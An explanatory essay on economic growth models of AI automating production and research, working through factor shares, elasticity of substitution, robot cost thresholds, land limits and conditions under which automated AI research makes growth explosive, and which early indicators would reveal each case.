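# Growth models in which AI automates nearly all work: what they predict for the start of the transition, and whether it is visible yet

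## The question and the growth theory needed to answer it

Economists use growth theory to study why a country's output rises over decades and how income is divided between workers and the owners of capital. Nearly all growth models describe economies in which people do most of the work. A smaller set describes full automation, in which machines can do, at some cost, essentially every task that employers now pay people to do. In most of these models, full automation replaces the slow, steady growth that rich countries have had since the nineteenth century with much faster growth, and a rising share of output goes to the machines' owners.

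If machines were about to take over nearly all work, which economic trends would appear first, and are they visible yet? The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which studies the economics of AI, is working on both questions. Its public tracker, *Tracking the economic singularity*, follows twelve US indicators, and on July 1, 2026 the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The lab defines transformation as an upheaval at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution that happens in far less time. Other authors use a numerical threshold. For example, Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reserves the term "explosive growth" for world output growing by more than 30% a year, which would double the economy in under three years.

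### Output, wages and the return on capital

A production function is a formula for the output an economy gets from its inputs. The simplest useful one has two inputs, capital K (machines, buildings, software) and labour L:

Y = F(AK, BL)

A is capital-augmenting technology, which affects output in the same way as adding capital. B is labour-augmenting technology, which affects output in the same way as adding workers, so doubling B raises output as much as doubling the workforce. Growth economists usually also assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both capital and labour doubles output.

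The same formula determines who earns what, provided that firms compete. The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more worker when the capital stock stays the same. If a firm paid less than this, a rival could offer its workers a little more and still profit, so the wage ends up equal to the marginal product. For the same reason, the rent on a machine equals the machine's marginal product. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a guide to the field that assumes no background in economics, shows that with constant returns, total wages and rents exactly equal output. The labour and capital shares of national income therefore add up to one.

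The elasticity of substitution, ε, determines how the split changes as machines multiply. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers, firms raise the number of machines per worker by ε percent. Capital and labour are gross substitutes if ε is above 1 and gross complements if it is below 1. Trammell and Korinek give an everyday example of each. Food does not replace other goods well, so as it became abundant, its price fell so far that people spent a smaller share of their income on it. Factory goods do replace handmade ones, and people spent a larger share of their income on them as factories multiplied.

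When ε is constant, the capital share divided by the labour share equals (AK/BL)^ρ, where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε. Suppose capital earns a third of income, roughly the historical figure, and the capital stock grows tenfold while the workforce and technology stay the same. At ε = 0.5, ρ is −1, so the ratio falls from 1/2 to 1/20 and capital's share falls to about 5% of income. At ε = 2, ρ is 0.5, so the ratio is multiplied by the square root of ten and capital's share rises to 61%. The table also includes the borderline case of ε = 1, known as Cobb-Douglas, in which the shares stay constant.

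| ε | Capital share (from 33%) | Output | Wage | Return on each unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | × 1.4 | × 2.0 | × 0.02 |
| 1 | 33% | × 2.2 | × 2.2 | × 0.22 |
| 2 | 61% | × 3.0 | × 1.7 | × 0.54 |

Wages rise in every row, even where labour's share of income falls by more than 40%, so a falling labour share does not imply a falling wage. The rows differ most in how much output can grow. At ε = 0.5, adding capital can never raise output more than 50% above its starting level, because there are too few people to work with the machines. At ε = 2, adding capital can raise output without limit.

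Most estimates put ε at or below 1 today, according to a survey by Gechert and colleagues cited in the later, more technical version of Trammell and Korinek's review (2023). Trammell and Korinek note that the economists Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman think capital and labour are already gross substitutes, but side with the majority, partly because gross substitution should make growth accelerate. Much of the theory of full automation concerns what happens if AI pushes ε above 1 and keeps it there.

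### Why growth has been steady

GDP per person in the United States has grown by around 2% a year for 150 years (Jones 2021, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*). Labour's share of income has also been roughly constant, at about two-thirds. Nicholas Kaldor drew attention to these regularities in 1957, and economists still call them the Kaldor facts.

Adding more machines cannot explain them. With ε below 1, each extra machine adds less than the one before, so growth would eventually stop and the capital share would shrink towards zero, as in the first row of the table. Neither has happened. Better machines cannot explain them either, because a rise in A has the same effect as more capital. The remaining candidate is B, the productivity of labour.

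The reason is that a bigger economy saves more and so accumulates more capital, such as machines, but does not automatically have more workers. Labour is therefore the scarce input, and inventions that make the scarce input more productive tend to be the most profitable. Trammell and Korinek take this argument from Daron Acemoglu.

Suppose B grows by 2% a year while A, the population and the saving rate stay constant. Effective labour, BL, then also grows by 2% a year. If capital were growing faster than that, output would grow more slowly than capital, so savings would add a smaller proportion to the capital stock each year and capital growth would slow. If capital were growing more slowly than effective labour, its growth would speed up for the opposite reason. Capital growth therefore settles at 2%, and so does output growth. The ratio AK/BL is then constant, so the factor shares are too,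 and wages rise by 2% a year. Economists call this a balanced growth path, and it reproduces both Kaldor facts.

But these facts describe only one era. In the estimates Davidson uses, the growth rate of world output first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The early figures are rough, but few would dispute that growth became much faster with the Industrial Revolution, and it would be hard to explain that change with a theory that rules out another like it.

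### Where better technology comes from

So far B has risen by itself. Models that leave its rise unexplained are exogenous growth models. In endogenous ones, technology comes from research inside the economy, and what makes research so powerful is that any number of people can use an idea at once. Jones gives the example of a spreadsheet program: a million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the program only once. With R for the number of researchers, a common way to write the process is:

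growth rate of B = θ · R^λ · B^(−β)

Here θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers contribute, and is below 1 if they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

Whether a fixed number of researchers can keep productivity growing at a constant rate depends on β. In a fully endogenous model, β is zero and they can do so forever. In a semi-endogenous model, β is positive, so growth keeps slowing if the number of researchers is fixed, and steady growth requires research effort to keep increasing. In the long run, B grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers, which cannot exceed population growth indefinitely.

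The evidence favours a positive β. Since the 1930s American research effort has multiplied while productivity growth has stayed flat or declined. The number of transistors on a computer chip rose steadily from 1971, by about 35% a year, but each doubling eventually took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Drawing on work with Nicholas Bloom and others, Jones estimates that β is about 3 for the US economy as a whole if λ is 1. With these values, a research workforce growing by 1% a year would sustain productivity growth of only a third of a percent a year.

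Actual growth has been much faster, and Jones credits more than 80% of it since 1950 to longer schooling, a better allocation of talent and a rising share of people in research. None of these changes can continue forever. If the semi-endogenous account is right, growth without AI would probably drift below 2%, so AI could already be contributing to growth even without an acceleration.

### Automating production, automating research, or both

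Talk of AI "automating the economy" runs together events that have quite different consequences in the models.

Automating production means that machines make goods and services, including more machines, without people. For example, robot factories could build robots that human scientists designed. Capital then replicates itself, and a shortage of workers no longer limits output. Trammell and Korinek find that, under almost any standard assumptions, growth rises dramatically and labour's share of income falls towards zero, even if technology improves no faster than before.

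If AI automated only research, people would still do other work, such as construction and care. In the equation above, R could then grow with the stock of computers instead of the population. Growth might rise for a time or accelerate without limit, depending on whether the extra research that new ideas make possible outweighs the rising difficulty of finding them. Labour would probably keep a positive share of income, since production would still need it. However, some growth models imply that something other than the number of researchers limits progress, perhaps the need to run experiments one after another. In that case, even a vast supply of artificial researchers could raise growth only so far.

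If machines take over both goods production and research, new ideas raise output, more output allows more machines to be built, and those machines produce more goods and ideas. In semi-endogenous models, this combination gives the strongest acceleration, at least until natural resources become scarce. A transition that starts with self-replicating factories ought to cause large changes in investment and factor shares, but Trammell and Korinek warn that one that starts in research might give very little warning in ordinary economic data.

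### Who built the models

Economists have worried about machines replacing labour since at least David Ricardo in 1821. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, predicted in 1960 that machines would soon replace all human labour. Yet in *The Shape of Automation* (1965) he expected productivity to keep rising without much acceleration. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, thinks these two beliefs are inconsistent, because productivity growth should speed up greatly if computers can do anything a person can.

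In Joseph Zeira's 1998 model, workers do each task until someone automates it, and capital does it from then on. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, express the model's growth rate as g/(1 − α), where g is the rate of general technical progress and α is the importance of the automated tasks, which is also the capital share. Raising α from one third to two thirds doubles growth. But two centuries of automation have not produced such a rise in growth, and the capital share did not rise this way over most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues account for this by making tasks gross complements, so that the tasks people still do become "weak links" that are essential, slow to improve, and expensive enough to keep income flowing to labour.

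Robin Hanson had meanwhile put numbers on the dramatic case in a 2001 working paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. He assumed that computer prices halve every two years and found that growth jumps from 4.3% to 45% a year once machines can fill human jobs cheaply. Nordhaus proposed empirical tests for an approaching singularity, his word for growth that speeds up without limit. Trammell and Korinek then combined the separate lines of research into one framework in a review that the *Annual Review of Economics* published in 2026.

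The newest models still differ on how much weak links, the tasks that are hard to improve, limit growth. As summarized in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti find that these tasks slow growth even when AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. Tom Davidson and colleagues find that growth can explode despite these bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

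### Long-run results and the first years

Nearly all of this theory concerns the long run. Trammell and Korinek, for example, wrote in 2020 that they would focus on long-run impacts "rather than transition dynamics". A result such as "the labour share tends to zero" describes where an economy ends up if the process continues indefinitely. The share could still change very little in the first decade.

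Suppose capital earns a third of income, ε jumps to 2 tomorrow, and effective capital then grows 3 percentage points a year faster than effective labour. After ten years, the labour share would have fallen only from 67% to 63%. An economist looking at the data could reasonably attribute that fall to something else, such as a change in market power or in the mix of industries.

Some variables may move in one direction at the start and reverse later. In several models, wages rise while machines take over part of the work and fall once machines can do all of it. The Stanford lab left the ratio of capital to output off its list of indicators because it could also reverse. Certain kinds of capital may proliferate before automation has raised output much, which would push the ratio up, but eventually each unit of capital would produce more and the ratio would fall.

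Predictions for the early years therefore need extra assumptions about how quickly tasks become automatable, how fast firms can build the machines, and what savers expect. Economists have much less evidence on any of these than on the elasticity of substitution or the difficulty of finding ideas.

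## Working out what happens when machines can do all production work

In the simplest case to analyse, machines and workers are interchangeable, and the changes are large and immediate. More realistic assumptions delay these changes, in some cases by decades, and under a few of them the changes don't appear in the statistics that economists would normally check.

### Interchangeable machines and workers

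Suppose a machine can do anything a worker can, so that an extra machine always adds the same amount to output, however few people there are. This is perfect substitution, or an infinite ε, and it turns the production function into a sum:

Y = AK + BL

People produce BL and machines produce AK. Since the economy can turn its output into more machines, Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

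Let s be the fraction of output that the economy invests and d the fraction of machines that wear out each year. The machine stock then grows by sY − dK a year. Dividing by K gives its growth rate:

growth rate of K = sA − d + sBL/K

The last term is investment out of what people produce. It shrinks towards zero as machines multiply and the workforce stays the same size, so growth settles at sA − d. With s = 0.2 and d = 0.05, growth can continue without any improvement in technology as long as each machine yields more than 0.25 units a year. At A = 0.5 the economy grows by 5% a year in the long run. At A = 1 it grows by 15% a year and doubles about every five years.

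Present-day capital would not pass that test. If capital earns a third of income and is worth three years of output, both plausible round numbers for a rich country, a unit of capital yields about 0.11 units a year. So machines have to be able to do every job and also be more than twice as productive, relative to their cost, as the average piece of capital is now.

If they are, the economy changes quickly in the first years. While machines produce only part of output, depreciation is smaller relative to output, which grows at sA minus d times the capital share. Suppose machines start by producing a third of output and A is 0.5. Growth then begins at 8.3% a year and slows towards 5%, while labour's share of income falls from 67% to 32% within ten years. These changes would be obvious without a subtle statistical test. But the example assumes that perfect substitutes arrive all at once and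 that all investment goes into them from the first day, which is hard to believe.

If A instead starts at 0.5 and rises by 5% a year, it reaches 1 after 14 years and 2 after 28. Leaving aside the workers' contribution, the machine stock grows by 5% a year at the start, 15% after 14 years and 35% after 28. Output grows 5 percentage points faster than the machine stock, because each machine also produces more. The labour share, BL/(AK + BL), falls towards zero faster than when A is constant, because both A and K are increasing.

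Inventors would have good reason to raise A, because once machines can replace workers, labour is no longer the scarce input and improving capital becomes more profitable than improving labour. Trammell and Korinek conclude that technical progress would shift towards capital, which is required for growth to accelerate.

All this assumes that people keep saving a constant fraction of output. Trammell and Korinek show that when the return on capital is rising, and interest rates with it, the standard theory of saving rules out a fall in saving large enough to stop growth from taking off, unless people become less and less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer. Saving also depends on how income is distributed. In a model by Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff, which Trammell and Korinek review, the young invest half their wages and the old consume everything they own. Better robots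 lower wages, so the young invest less, and after a brief rise output falls. Automation could therefore make an economy poorer, but people who live mainly on wages currently save less than those who live mainly on capital income, so a shift of income towards capital would more likely raise saving.

### Good but imperfect substitutes

Machines can drive growth without being perfect substitutes for workers, provided that ε stays above 1. Trammell and Korinek compare the rate at which capital could expand by itself, sA − d, with the growth rate of labour-augmenting technology. In the long run, output grows at the lower of the two rates when capital and labour are gross complements (ε below 1) and at the higher one when they are gross substitutes (ε above 1). If capital could expand by 5% a year and labour-augmenting technology grows by 2%, pushing ε above 1 raises long-run growth from 2% to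 5%. If capital could expand by only 1% a year, the same change would raise growth from 1% to 2%, the growth rate of labour-augmenting technology.

The long run may take decades to arrive, though. Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and technical progress that makes capital 10% more productive every year. Growth takes about 70 years to pass 200% a year, the top of his chart. Wages eventually grow very fast too, even though labour's share tends to zero. Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates in this simulation although the rate of innovation never changes. The acceleration comes entirely from capital's growing weight in production.

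That weight grows slowly because, at ε = 1.25, ρ is only 0.2, so the ratio of capital's share to labour's share rises with the fifth root of effective capital per worker. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share passes 80%. For capital's share to rise from one third to 80%, the ratio must rise eightfold, from 1/2 to 4. This requires effective capital per worker to grow by a factor of 8⁵, or about 33,000. At ε = 2, a 64-fold increase would be enough.

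The next table shows the early decades of such an economy. Nordhaus does not state his saving rate, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and do not reproduce his curve. They assume s = 0.2 and d = 0.05, and that capital initially earns a third of income and is worth two years of output.

| Year | Output growth | Capital share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 33% |
| 10 | 6.2% | 40% |
| 20 | 8.0% | 48% |
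| 30 | 10.7% | 57% |
| 50 | 21.5% | 77% |

Growth rises by little more than a tenth of a percentage point a year in the first decade, a change that an ordinary boom or recession would hide. The capital share rises by about 0.7 percentage points a year, which statisticians would notice but might well attribute to something else. An observer in the tenth year would have trouble telling this economy from one having a good decade.

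The path could be slower or faster than this. Progress of 10% a year is realistic for computers but not for buildings or trucks, and Nordhaus notes that slower growth in effective capital would make the wait much longer. However, he also keeps the elasticity, ε, at 1.25 forever. If AI kept getting better at replacing people, ε would presumably keep rising, which could shorten the slow early period. I expect the fixed elasticity to matter more than the saving rate.

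Substitution by consumers works even more slowly. In Nordhaus's example, computers make up 2% of spending, their makers' productivity grows by 10% a year while other producers' stays flat, and the elasticity of demand between the two kinds of goods is again 1.25. After ten years, computers' share of spending has risen to 2.6%, and total consumption growth has risen from 1.20% to 1.26% a year. This effect is also limited, since consumption can never grow faster than output in the fastest-improving industry.

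### Robots that are possible but too expensive

Engineers might know how to build a robot that can do any job long before a firm would want to buy one. Trammell and Korinek, following Hanson, describe this situation with a production function in which capital takes two forms:

Y = T · E^α · (L + θR)^(1−α)

E is capital in the form of equipment, R is capital in the form of robots, and T is total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. A unit of capital built as robots does the work of θ people, so a robot that replaces one person costs 1/θ units of capital. (This θ is unrelated to the constant in the research equation.)

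As long as there are no robots, another unit of equipment adds αY/K to output. A unit of capital built as robots would instead add θ(1 − α)Y/L, because it supplies the labour of θ people and each person's marginal product is (1 − α)Y/L. Firms start building robots when the second amount exceeds the first, which happens once

K/L > α/((1 − α)θ)

With α = 1/3, the right-hand side is 1/(2θ), so a robot is worth buying once it costs less than twice the capital per worker. If the average worker used $300,000 of capital, the limit would be $600,000. This assumes that a robot lasts as long as other capital and works the same hours as a person. A robot that worked three shifts a day would be worth up to three times as much.

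Before the economy reaches this point, the price of a robot could fall by 90% without any firm buying one, and growth and factor shares would not change. With R at zero, the formula is an ordinary Cobb-Douglas function, so capital keeps earning a third of income and output stays on its balanced growth path.

Ordinary growth also brings the threshold closer, since capital per worker rises while the cost of a given robot does not. Suppose a robot costs ten times the capital per worker, so this ratio has to fall by a factor of five to reach the threshold. If capital per worker grows by 2% a year and robots never get cheaper, that takes 81 years. If robots also get 20% cheaper every year, it takes less than seven. Trammell and Korinek infer that if machines that can do all work are possible at some cost, fast growth is likely to arrive eventually, whether or not current data suggest it is near.

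The crossing itself may be hard to notice. The speed of the transition depends much more on how quickly robots get cheaper afterwards. In an economy initially growing by 2% a year, with the same saving and depreciation rates as before and a constant cost of robots, output growth rises only to 2.1% ten years after the crossing and 2.4% after thirty. Labour's share falls more visibly, from 67% to 62% after ten years and 52% after thirty. If the cost of robots instead falls by 18% a year, growth exceeds 8% after only five years, and labour's share is down to about 40%.

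In Hanson's model, growth jumps from 4.3% to 45% a year once computers pass the threshold at which they take over human labour. The model assumes that computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of about 35% a year. Before the threshold, computers have a weight of 2% in production. Cheaper computers, better general technology and population growth together contribute 2.1% a year, and dividing by 0.48 to allow for capital accumulation gives 4.3%. After the threshold, computers also take on human labour's 25% weight, which brings their total to 27%. The combined contribution rises to 10.4% a year and the divisor falls to 0.23, which gives 45%.

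The jump also depends on two generous assumptions: investors supply as much capital as the economy can use at a constant interest rate, and new machines are ready for work as soon as they are ordered. Factories take years to build, so the jump would probably be a steep climb in practice. Hanson's result still holds after some other changes to the model. If jobs that only people can do keep a 5% weight in production, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. In a version with many types of jobs, machines could go from doing a quarter of them to three quarters in four years, although this assumes output per person is already growing by 22% a year.

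### Land and natural resources

Machines cannot build land, and they need energy and minerals. Economists usually model such inputs by giving them a fixed share of income, as in a Cobb-Douglas function. Long-run growth then follows the formula from Aghion and colleagues, g/(1 − α), where α is now the share of everything that investment can multiply. At a capital share of one third, steady growth is 1.5 times g. If machines replace labour and land earns 5% of income, it is g/(1 − 0.95), or 20 times g. An economy that now grows by 2% a year would eventually grow by about 27% a year.

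Growth would take generations to reach 20 times g if the saving rate stayed the same. Suppose machines already do all the work that labour did, but capital is initially growing by 2% a year and is no more productive than before. With s = 0.2 and d = 0.05, output grows by 3.2% a year at first, 4.1% after ten years and 6% after thirty. A land share of 5% therefore does little to limit growth in the long run, but 20 times g is a poor guide to the first years. Much faster early growth would require a jump in saving or in the productivity of machines.

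If land or energy is a gross complement to machines, output eventually stops growing unless technology makes resources go further, and the owners of resources receive nearly all income. Trammell and Korinek doubt this will happen soon. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, with no clear upward trend, and humanity's energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface. According to Nordhaus, the energy needed for a computation has also fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers.

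These arguments apply better to the long run than to the start of the transition. Trammell and Korinek note that energy is often much harder to replace with other inputs over a short period than over a long one. A sudden boom in machine-building could therefore run into a shortage of power stations even if sunlight is practically unlimited. The share of income spent on energy would then rise early in the transition, and output would grow more slowly than models that leave out resources predict.

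### Machines that build machines

In the models so far, the economy can turn any output into robots. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, treat robot-making as a separate industry and find that it can determine what happens to the whole economy.

In their worked example, the robot industry combines machines with labour at an elasticity of 1/2, and a robot does the work of ν people. If machines become so abundant that they cost almost nothing, each unit of labour can produce at most two robots, so a robot can produce at most 2ν robots. If ν is above 1/2, robots can more than replace themselves. The economy then grows without limit, provided that some households are patient enough to keep investing, and labour's share of income falls to zero. If ν is 1/2 or less, nobody builds robots, growth stops, and labour keeps half of all income. Neither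 outcome requires technical progress, and a small difference in ν can determine which one occurs.

The sharp divide is partly an artefact of the example, since continuing technical progress could push ν past the threshold. Still, full automation follows in the example even though capital and labour are gross complements in the robot industry. An estimated elasticity of substitution below 1 between machines and workers in a particular industry therefore does not rule out full automation of the economy.

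Ray and Mookherjee expect labour's share to decline gradually if some occupations suit people much better than robots. It can stay above zero if machines can never fully take over certain industries, if people can improve their skills within an occupation without limit, or if consumers spend a growing share of their income on things people make as they get richer.

Automation could also stop at the capital goods industries, while consumer goods and services still need workers. Machines would then build machines without human help, so the capital stock would grow at sA − d, where s is now the fraction of capital used to make capital goods. If consumption is a Cobb-Douglas function of capital and labour, it grows at α times that rate. With A = 1, s = 0.2, d = 0.05 and α = 1/3, the capital stock grows by 15% a year and consumption by 5%. Both growth rates increase if A rises. Labour's share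 of income stays constant.

Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends on an elasticity of exactly 1 in consumer goods. Above 1, labour's share falls, and below 1, a lack of labour eventually limits consumption. Setting it aside seems reasonable for the long run but less so for the first years, because an elasticity close to 1 gives nearly the same result. At 0.9, a tenfold rise in capital per worker would increase labour's share of income from consumer goods production from 67% to 72%, so the labour share alone would look reassuring during an investment boom.

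The boom would also be visible in other data. In the example with 15% capital growth, machines become about 10% cheaper relative to consumer goods every year. Human workers would also disappear from the supply chains of the capital goods industries. This would raise those goods' network-adjusted capital share, which is the share of their price that becomes capital income, counting every stage of production.

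### Early signs in each case

The table lists what each case implies for roughly the first decade, using the numerical examples above.

| Case | Output growth | Labour's share | Most useful early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes, constant A = 0.5 | Jumps to about 8%, then eases | Halves in ten years | Growth and labour's share together |
| Perfect substitutes, rising A | Jumps and keeps rising | Falls even faster | Growth and labour's share together |
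| Elasticity of 1.25, A rising by 10% a year | Rises by about 1 point | Falls by about 7 points | Steady fall in labour's share |
| Robots still too expensive | No change | No change | Robot cost relative to capital per worker |
| Robots worth building, constant cost | Almost no change | Falls by about 5 points | Steady fall in labour's share |
| Robots worth building, cost falling by 18% a year | Above 8% within five years | About 40% within five years | Investment in robots |
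| Land share of 5%, labour already replaced | Rises from 3% to 4% | Close to zero | Rising land rents |
| Only capital goods automated | Fast for capital goods, slower for consumption | Constant | Falling relative price of machines |

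## Adding automated research: when the feedback speeds growth up and when it does not

In the last section's models, technology either stood still or improved at a rate that nothing else in the economy affected. In reality, people develop technology, mostly at desk jobs, and AI could replace them before it replaces builders or nurses. Trammell and Korinek cite a study that ranked 11 groups of jobs by exposure to language models, with scientists and researchers at the top.

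The two exponents in the research equation, β and λ, largely determine whether growth would then accelerate without limit or only for a few years.

### Machines in place of researchers

Let A now stand for the general level of technology, instead of capital-augmenting technology alone. If a constant fraction of the workforce L does research, the semi-endogenous equation becomes

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−β) · L^λ

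where ∝ means "is proportional to". As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much additional researchers contribute.

Suppose AI lets capital do the research while production still needs people. The capital stock K then grows in line with output, which is roughly proportional to AL, so AL takes the place of L:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−β) · (AL)^λ = A^(λ−β) · L^λ

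Better technology now makes the next idea harder to find (the −β in the exponent), but it also lets the economy build more machines to search for it (the λ). If λ is larger than β, growth accelerates even with a constant population. If β is larger, each advance slows the next one, and growth lasts only as long as the population grows.

Nicholas Bloom and co-authors estimated in 2020 that λ/β is about 1/3, so β is much larger than λ. Growth is constant when (β − λ) times the growth rate of technology equals λ times population growth. Long-run growth is therefore λ/(β − λ) times population growth, or about half of it. Before automation, it is λ/β times population growth, or about a third of it. If the population grows by 1% a year, automating every research job raises long-run growth from about 0.33% to 0.5% a year. If the population is constant, automation has no effect on long-run growth.

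The first years could still be remarkable, because the supply of researchers could jump. Trammell and Korinek start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ computations a second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The computing capacity of these chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that pace, it would grow tenfold in less than three years.

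A simple example shows how long a burst might last. Suppose technology is improving by 1% a year, sustained by research effort that grows at 3% a year. Automation then suddenly multiplies that effort by ten, after which it continues to grow at 3%. With λ = 1 and β = 3, technology at first improves by 10% a year, but the rate falls to 4.4% after five years and 3.0% after ten because the easy ideas run out. The jump eventually leaves technology permanently about 2.2 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

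However, Bloom's data determine only the ratio of λ to β, which is enough to predict the long-run effects but not the first year. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1.5, the long-run effects are the same, but technology improves by only 3.2% a year at first and still improves by 2.4% a year after ten years.

Trammell and Korinek also suspect that the acceleration would be permanent in practice. Machines that can do all production work are possible in principle, and faster research would bring them sooner.

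### When machines do both kinds of work

Now let capital contribute to production and research, and keep the population constant, so that labour drops out of the formulas:

Y ∝ A · K^α

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−β) · K^ξ

Here α is capital's share of income in production, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the weight of capital in research. If the saving rate is constant, capital eventually becomes proportional to output, so K ∝ A · K^α. Solving for K gives K ∝ A^(1/(1−α)). At α = 1/3, a 10% improvement in technology raises the capital stock by about 15%. At α = 0.9 it raises the capital stock by about 160%, because more capital produces more output, much of the gain becomes capital again, and so on. Substituting K into the research equation gives

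growth rate of A ∝ A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

Growth is explosive, in the sense that its rate keeps rising, if the exponent is positive:

ξ/(1 − α) > β

This condition concerns only whether growth speeds up, so an economy can meet it long before output growth reaches Davidson's threshold of 30% a year. The table uses ξ = 1 and β = 3.

| Capital share α | ξ/(1 − α) | Exponent on A | Growth rate of A once A has doubled |
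|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.5 | −1.5 | × 0.35 |
| 1/2 | 2 | −1 | × 0.5 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 0 | unchanged |
| 3/4 | 4 | 1 | × 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | × 128 |

The feedback loop becomes explosive once capital's share passes two thirds, about double its historical level. If capital has a weight of only 0.5 in research, the threshold rises to 83%. The two-thirds figure also depends on β = 3 describing total factor productivity, which is what A means in this production function. If β = 3 instead describes technology that makes workers more productive, as in the calculation for automated research alone, the equivalent β is 4.5 and the threshold is 78%.

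Growth in an economy just past the threshold would not feel explosive. If technology starts out improving by 1% a year, then at α = 3/4 the rate rises to 1.25% after twenty years and 2% after fifty. At α = 0.9, the same starting rate rises to 3.3% within ten years and heads towards infinity in the fifteenth. Both calculations assume that capital keeps up with output from the start. Factories and power stations take time to build, so actual growth would probably be slower at first.

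If machines fully replace labour in production, α approaches 1 and the condition holds for any β, as long as capital has some weight in research. Land does little to prevent this. With a land share of 5%, 1/(1 − α) is 20, so at β = 3 a capital weight of 0.15 in research is enough. Natural resources that are gross complements to machines would eventually slow growth again, but Trammell and Korinek expect a substantial period of acceleration first. With ξ = 1 and β = 3, growth would keep accelerating until resources' share of income rose from below 5% to a third.

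### Why the feedback may be stronger than the estimates imply

The ratio of 1/3 comes from research by people, and machines may get more out of additional resources. A government that doubles its research budget today gets more people, who have separate brains and communicate slowly. A laboratory could instead build one larger, well-integrated AI system, which might raise λ. Trammell and Korinek also mention a model by Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, in which ideas get harder to find partly because a human brain cannot consider many existing ideas together. A large AI model might do this better, which would lower β.

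Laboratories can also copy their best researcher. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that average ability fell as a larger share of the population went into research, and estimate that λ/β would be about 3/5 without this decline. At 3/5, automating research alone gives long-run growth of 1.5 times population growth, compared with half of population growth at 1/3. If λ/β is 3/5 and machines take over research completely, so that ξ equals λ, growth becomes explosive once capital's share of production passes 40%, which is not far above its historical level of a third.

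Research on chips and software has had much better returns than research in the economy as a whole. According to Trammell and Korinek, chip efficiency has grown five times as fast as the number of semiconductor researchers, which implies a λ/β of about 5 if none of that gain came from discoveries outside the industry. For AI software, they cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability has roughly halved each year, while the number of researchers has grown a little more slowly than efficiency, which implies a ratio above 1.

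When the ratio is above 1, AI could improve itself faster and faster without more chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many virtual researchers, who then work on the next improvement. Writers on AI call this loop a software intelligence explosion when it runs away. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) compares it with an older loop in which better chips power better tools for designing chips. In the AI loop, machines could take over a growing share of research tasks, so each advance would speed up more of the work.

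A small difference in the ratio determines whether software progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose λ is 1 and software has become a thousand times more efficient while the stock of chips stayed the same. Software is then improving four times as fast as at the start if β is 0.8, but less than a fifth as fast if β is 1.25.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that software efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort, and that the first systems able to fully automate AI development might create dramatically better ones within months. But it measures research effort by the number of human researchers, who have also had far more computing power for their experiments each year. If some of the progress came from that added computing power, research effort grew faster than the number of researchers, and the true ratio of efficiency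 growth to effort growth is lower.

### Connections between chips, software and the wider economy

Several feedback loops together could sustain accelerating growth even if none could alone. Suppose λ/β is 0.6 for both software and chips. Software cannot keep accelerating on a fixed stock of computers, and neither can chip design if software stays the same. But the number of virtual researchers depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip efficiency, so doubling both quadruples it. The two ratios therefore add up to 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1.

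*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this reasoning to a network of research sectors. Progress in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In 2025, the same four economists worked on a similar condition in a model where better hardware and better software both add to the number of virtual researchers.

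In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. A different estimate for software could change this result a lot. The 5% figure is perhaps more informative than the six years, because it may mean that even modest automation outside AI research matters.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, which draws on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Tom Houlden, estimates the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are judgements, but the order makes sense because a second chip factory can double production without any new ideas. Software can change the fastest, so acceleration there would give less warning than acceleration in chip production,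 where a factory takes years to build.

### Work that more researchers cannot speed up

In standard growth models, additional researchers may bring diminishing returns, but enough of them can make technology advance at any speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

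Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If a project takes 100 days, and 10 of those are spent on steps that must be done in order, even an unlimited number of researchers could finish it at most ten times as fast. More chips would let them run more experiments at the same time, but only faster chips or better methods would shorten the 10 days.

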